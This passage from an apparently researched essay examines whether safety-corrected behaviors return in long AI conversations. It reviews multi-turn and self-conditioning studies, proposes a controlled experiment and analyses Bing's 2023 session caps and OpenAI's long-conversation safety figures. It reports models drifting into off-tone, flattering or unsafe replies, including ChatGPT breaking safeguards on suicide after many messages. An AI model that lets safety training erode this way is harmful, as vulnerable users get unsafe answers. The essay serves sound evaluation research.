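*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) kept the user's information the same but varied the number of messages it was spread across. The researchers took instructions from existing tests, including programming and mathematics, and split each one into pieces. For example, a word problem about the time needed to make 60 snowballs became five short messages.

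In the three main conditions, a model received the original instruction, a list of all the pieces in one message, or at most one piece per turn from a simulated user. The list is the important control because if a model does well with it but badly over several turns, the rewording can't be the reason.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65% when the information arrived over several turns. (The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, so the paper must average in more than one way.) The drop appeared even in short conversations of two turns, so length is an unlikely cause. A model's best runs were only slightly worse over several turns, but the gap between its best and worst runs grew a great deal.

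The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too soon, and then kept relying on that answer after new information showed it was wrong. So turns may do most of their harm when the model commits to an early answer. Laban and colleagues also argue that tests made of self-contained subtasks overestimate how well models handle conversations. This fits the explanation, because a model can answer a self-contained question without guessing what comes later.

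The experiment measured performance on tasks, so the 25-point drop doesn't estimate how much more often a corrected behavior would return. The conditions also differed in more than the number of turns, since a model that receives one piece at a time lacks information at first. The comparison is still well suited to studying corrected behavior. A researcher could give a model the same background and request in one message or over ten turns, and count how often the corrected behavior appears. The list condition would still be necessary, because cutting a request into pieces can change how likely it is to elicit the behavior.

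In another of their conditions, the user sends the pieces one by one and then restates all of them in a final message. That message contains everything the model needs, just as the list does. If the model still behaves differently, the cause must be somewhere in the earlier conversation.

If the increase in unreliability holds for corrected behaviors, one clean run of a long conversation is weaker evidence of safety than one clean run of a short one, so a test should repeat each conversation several times.

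### Mistakes in the model's own history

The many-shot results suggest that a model's own bad replies could act as demonstrations once a behavior has returned. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

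The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, chose what share of the totals in them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically produce a new one. For example, if the last total was 40 when it should have been 50, and the next number was 7, 47 was correct.

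This design separates the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, which are mixed in an ordinary conversation. When the history contains no mistakes, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. Any further decline when the share of mistakes rises at the same length comes from the mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found both effects and call the effect of mistakes self-conditioning.

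The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length hardly hurt them. They still got worse as the share of planted mistakes rose. A developer who tested a large model only with error-free filler could wrongly conclude that long conversations are harmless.

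Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement training may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model had to work out each answer afresh. For models without reasoning, cutting earlier turns from the context reduced the effect. Asking the model to check its own answers did not remove it.

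The reasoning result may not apply to corrected behaviors. A model can work out a sum without relying on its earlier totals, but it often has no independent way to determine how flattering or formal its next reply should be. *ContextEcho* found both strong and weak drifters among models with reasoning and among those without it. Arithmetic mistakes are also failures of ability, whereas a corrected behavior is something the model can do but has learned to avoid. Safety training may also teach a model to recover from a bad reply, as it seemed to in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

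Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in varying shares of the earlier turns, up to all of them. For studying the return of corrected behavior, the most useful part of a curve plotted against that share is the end where very few earlier replies contain mistakes.

### A design that separates the causes

A single experiment could combine these controls. It needs a behavior that training has made rare, and conversations of at least 40 turns between a user and the corrected model. After turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, the researcher copies the conversation and asks the same test question in the copy, one that gives the behavior a chance to appear. Testing the same conversations at all five points matters because conversations that reach turn 40 may differ from those that end earlier.

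At each point, the test question is asked separately after seven different contexts. All but the empty one have the same length. The rates in the table are invented, but they match the opening example, in which the behavior's rate rose from 2% at turn 1 to 14% at turn 40.

| Context before the test question | Rate at turn 40 | Change from the row above | Cause isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | – | – |
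| Filler in one message | 3% | +1 | Length |
| The same filler over 40 turns | 3% | 0 | Number of turns |
| A neutral conversation on another subject, with good replies | 5% | +2 | Real content of any kind |
| A neutral conversation on the same subject, with good replies | 6% | +1 | Subject |
| The actual user messages, with every bad reply replaced by a good one | 10% | +4 | The user's pressure |
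| The actual conversation | 14% | +4 | The model's own bad replies |

Each row differs from the one above it in one main respect, and the changes in rate between rows add up to the full 12-point rise. In this example, a longer context accounts for one point and the number of turns for none. Without the controls, the data would show only that the rate rises with the turn number.

If the correction is a system prompt, the experiment needs one more pair of contexts to test the effect of distance between the instruction and the test question. Both contexts contain the same filler over the same number of turns, but the instruction comes at the start of one and directly before the test question in the other. Because the contexts are equally long, any difference in how often the corrected behavior returns must come from the instruction's position. This pair isn't needed when the correction exists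 only in the model's weights, because it then has no position in the text.

Several details could spoil the comparison. A replacement reply has to make sense with the user message that follows it, or the experiment will measure the effect of an incoherent conversation. (The arithmetic task avoided this problem because the next word never depended on the model's answer.) The filler rows need two kinds of filler. The causes may also interact. If bad replies matter more in a long context than in a short one, for example, the four points in the last row would depend on context length. Repeating the last comparison at turn 5, with the same number of bad replies, would test for this.

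Researchers should test the uncorrected model in the same contexts to see whether a factor, such as the number of turns or the context length, weakens the correction or makes any model more likely to show the behavior.

The main obstacle is sample size. A researcher needs about 1,000 conversations per context to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 14%, and about 8,000 for the difference between 5% and 6%, if the groups are independent. Comparing versions of the same conversation can reduce these numbers. With 1,000 conversations, six contexts at five points each, plus one empty context, the model has to write 31,000 replies. Ding and colleagues paid 3.5 to 5.9 cents per reply in two of their smaller tests on Sonnet 5. At that rate, the replies would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,800, not including the cost of generating and editing the conversations.

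For a much rarer behavior, even 8,000 conversations may produce too few cases. The researcher could then measure the NLL of a prepared bad answer, if the model's developer provides the probabilities. The filler rows would be essential for this measurement, because the NLL may fall as the context grows even if the correction is still working.

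## What developers report about long conversations in deployed products

The companies that run chatbots have records of far more long conversations than any researcher could simulate. Microsoft and OpenAI have published mostly warnings, descriptions of product changes and summary scores about these conversations, which are hard to use to calculate how often corrected behavior returns.

### The Bing session caps

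In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post on the first seven days of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside the tone Microsoft had designed. Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, though Microsoft thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

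The cap followed on February 17, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft announced it in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, citing the confusing effect of very long sessions. Users were limited to 50 turns per day and five per session, after which they had to start a new topic with an empty context. The cap both shortened the context and gave users less time to push the model toward a different tone, so its success or failure couldn't show whether context length or user pressure mattered more.

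Microsoft added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap would therefore inconvenience few people, but these figures don't measure how often Bing misbehaved at any conversation length. The 15-question mark described where trouble appeared, without giving a rate of misbehavior before or after it.

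Five days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced a slightly higher cap and attributed the original limit to "a handful of cases." Microsoft also acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions, and tests that stop after a few turns can't detect a risk that rises in later turns.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
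| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| About February 22 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |

News reports describe the later steps: Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, Digital Trends (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Several of them quote Microsoft executives. During this period, Microsoft also added a turn counter below each reply so that users could see how close they were to the limit.

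Within about five weeks, Microsoft had raised the cap past the conversation length at which it first described problems. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had tested the last increase over a weekend and everything looked fine, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*. A weekend is long enough to catch a common problem, but if a behavior returns in one of every 10,000 long conversations, a company needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

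### OpenAI's warning and its 95% figure

In August 2025, OpenAI warned that safety training may degrade over a long exchange. As a general example, it said ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages.

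The model is also only one part of the product. OpenAI uses separate programs called classifiers to detect and block replies that violate its rules, and ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. A corrected behavior could return in the model's output without the user seeing it, so its measured rate can differ between the model and the product.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations." It tested them on a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios, chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. According to a chart caption, the conversations involved requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and the October version of GPT-5 was safer and more reliable as the conversations went on.

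The announcement's text doesn't give the number of conversations, their length in turns or tokens, or the definition of reliability. If 95% is the share of conversations whose last reply was safe, one conversation in 20 ended with an unsafe reply. If it is the share of all replies that were safe, and failures are independent, 87% of 40-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The first reading seems more likely, because OpenAI has since said that its standard tests grade only the final reply.

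The chart may compare results by conversation length, which the text does not do. According to Mordi, writing for the site Aigazine, the chart shows that the August version became less safe as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed near 100%. This second-hand account deserves little weight. If it is accurate, OpenAI had measured a correction that weakened with length and then reduced the weakening through further training, and the chart would be more informative than the headline figure.

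The figure also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's other scores, because the questions came from different sets. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests published the same day, gives the October version 93.3% on conversations about self-harm intent and 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. Both scores are below 95%, but that isn't evidence that the model is safer in long conversations.

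### Tests that begin after a bad reply

The same addendum compares the August and October versions on 13 categories of difficult conversation. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. Each category has one score per model, with no breakdown by conversation length.

Some of that improvement could come from OpenAI's choice of conversations, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of all conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI has other evidence that the improvement was real. It estimated that undesired responses in production traffic fell by 65%,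 both in conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model, though pairs of clinicians agreed on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

The content of the conversations matters more for measuring return. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI writes that its offline tests (run outside the live product) "are typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models." The bad behavior is therefore already in the context when the tested model writes its first reply. Such a test measures whether the model continues the behavior or recovers, but it can't estimate the hazard of a first return. The many-shot experiments suggest that these histories make failure more likely, so 93% on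 seeded conversations is probably a better result than 93% on clean ones.

OpenAI compared these offline tests with early measurements on live traffic, where it gave different users different models. The two sets of results sometimes conflicted. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better online, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the online result. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model offline but slightly better online, though OpenAI had low confidence in the online result.

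Both results can be right, because a model may become worse at recovering from a long, bad conversation history while also becoming less likely to produce one. Few live conversations resemble the seeded ones, so the second change could have the larger effect on online results. Developers studying the return of corrected behavior would need to measure the two changes separately.

### One score for a whole conversation

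OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests that come closer to a study of whether corrected behavior returns. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the tested model and adapts to its replies. OpenAI grades each of the model's replies, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
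| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, but the share of replies that broke policy on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reports that this increase was not statistically significant, which suggests that the test had few conversations or that the violations were concentrated in a few of them. On self-harm, 8.7% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies broke policy, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

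These scores all pool replies from every turn, so they can't show whether violations became more frequent as the conversations continued. Very different patterns of violations can produce the same score. The next table illustrates this with invented conversations of 20 replies each, where 90% of the replies in every row comply.

| Pattern | Violations at reply 1 | Violations at reply 20 | Conversations with a violation |
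|---|---|---|---|
| An independent 10% risk at every reply | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| Every conversation fails at reply 19 and stays bad | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One conversation in ten is bad throughout | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the middle row shows the corrected behavior returning. A company that saw this pattern would need to fix long conversations, while one that saw the pattern in the last row would need to find out what is wrong with one conversation in ten. OpenAI already grades each reply, so it could publish the score by turn without running a new test. But those scores would not separate the effect of the simulated user's growing pressure from any weakening of the correction.

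The measure also doesn't capture anything that stays within policy. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health measures track only whether the model broke a rule, when it matters more whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A model whose replies become steadily colder or more flattering over 50 turns could keep a perfect score if none of them breaks a rule.

In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests, including those for mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting used in the product, because most usage is at that setting. A model that reasons longer before it answers might produce a different curve over a long conversation.

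### Using earlier messages as a warning

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a message can look harmless on its own when the wider conversation or several conversations together suggest danger. The company reported that it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of such patterns but gave no figures.

OpenAI published the figures in May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had trained the model to make better use of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It had also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, but OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

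| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If a 50% improvement means that safe replies became one and a half times as common, their rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, removing a third of the failures, or from 64% to 96%, removing nearly nine-tenths of them. OpenAI also doesn't say how many turns the long conversations had.

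OpenAI also tested the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations without the user ever seeing the summary.

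These tests measure whether a model takes into account what the user revealed earlier, not whether a corrected behavior returns. In a return, the same request gets a good reply early and a bad one late. In these tests, a request may deserve a helpful answer at turn 1 and a refusal at turn 40 because of what the user revealed in between. The model fails by paying too little attention to the conversation. In the many-shot experiments, it failed by following the conversation too closely. A training method could easily reduce one of these failures and increase the other, so a company should report them separately.

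Safety summaries also mean that the usual assumption that a new conversation starts from the old baseline may not hold, because text from an earlier conversation can influence the first reply even though the weights haven't changed. A researcher testing such a product needs a new account as well as a new conversation.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity scenarios, including those where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This claim, too, is about how well the model recognizes danger.

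### Why usage logs can't supply a return rate

A company with millions of conversations could plot the number of bad replies at each turn. The plot would show what users experienced, but not whether long conversations weaken a correction.

One reason is that long conversations involve different users and subjects than short ones, so the overall rate can rise with length even if the model behaves the same at every turn, as in the earlier example of factual and personal conversations. Donated logs have a further selection problem because volunteers chose which of their coding sessions to give to *ContextEcho*.

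Sorting conversations by subject helps less when the subject is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught all of these messages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would still flag about ten ordinary messages for each correct flag. The failure rate among flagged messages would mostly reflect ordinary conversation. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the numbers it reports.

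The replies users get also affect whether they stay. Suppose 1,000 people make a request that the model should refuse, and it refuses 900 of them. Half of the refused users leave, but only a tenth of the other 100 do. Of the 540 who continue, 90 have received a bad reply, so the share of ongoing conversations with a bad reply has risen from 10% to 17%, even though the model has sent no more replies. The people who stay after a refusal may also be more determined, which would make later requests harder. Departures like these violate the usual assumption that censoring is independent of the outcome.

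Some users who leave a conversation open a new one and ask again. If the model complies on the second attempt, the log records a failure at turn 1, even though the user had already been pressing for some time. Linking conversations by user would reveal this but would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

Products change while their logs accumulate, and the Bing caps are an extreme example. After February 17, 2023, no session could contain a fifteenth turn until the cap reached 15 in March. Microsoft was also updating the service during this period, and a spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2023) said it had already done so several times by February 17. A plot of all sessions under the caps would therefore compare early turns from many versions of Bing with late turns from only the newest ones. If the updates worked, long sessions would look safer than they were.

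The model can change within a conversation. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer models. A drop in bad replies after the switch could therefore come from the new model's weights rather than from anything in the conversation. Researchers could separate these causes only if the log recorded which model wrote each reply.

OpenAI already has a way to test a new model on conversations users had with an older one. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic on GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the final reply. An automatic system then labeled the new replies. Every labeled reply therefore comes from the new model and responds to a real user's message. But the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model, so the new model's own mistakes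 cannot build up.

Replacing only the final reply also gives just one measurement per conversation, at whatever turn the user stopped. OpenAI could instead have the new model answer at turns 1, 10 and 40 of the same conversations. This would produce a curve across turns for one model and one group of users, although the users' messages would still differ from turn to turn. Asking the same test question at each of those turns, in a copy of the conversation, would remove that difference.
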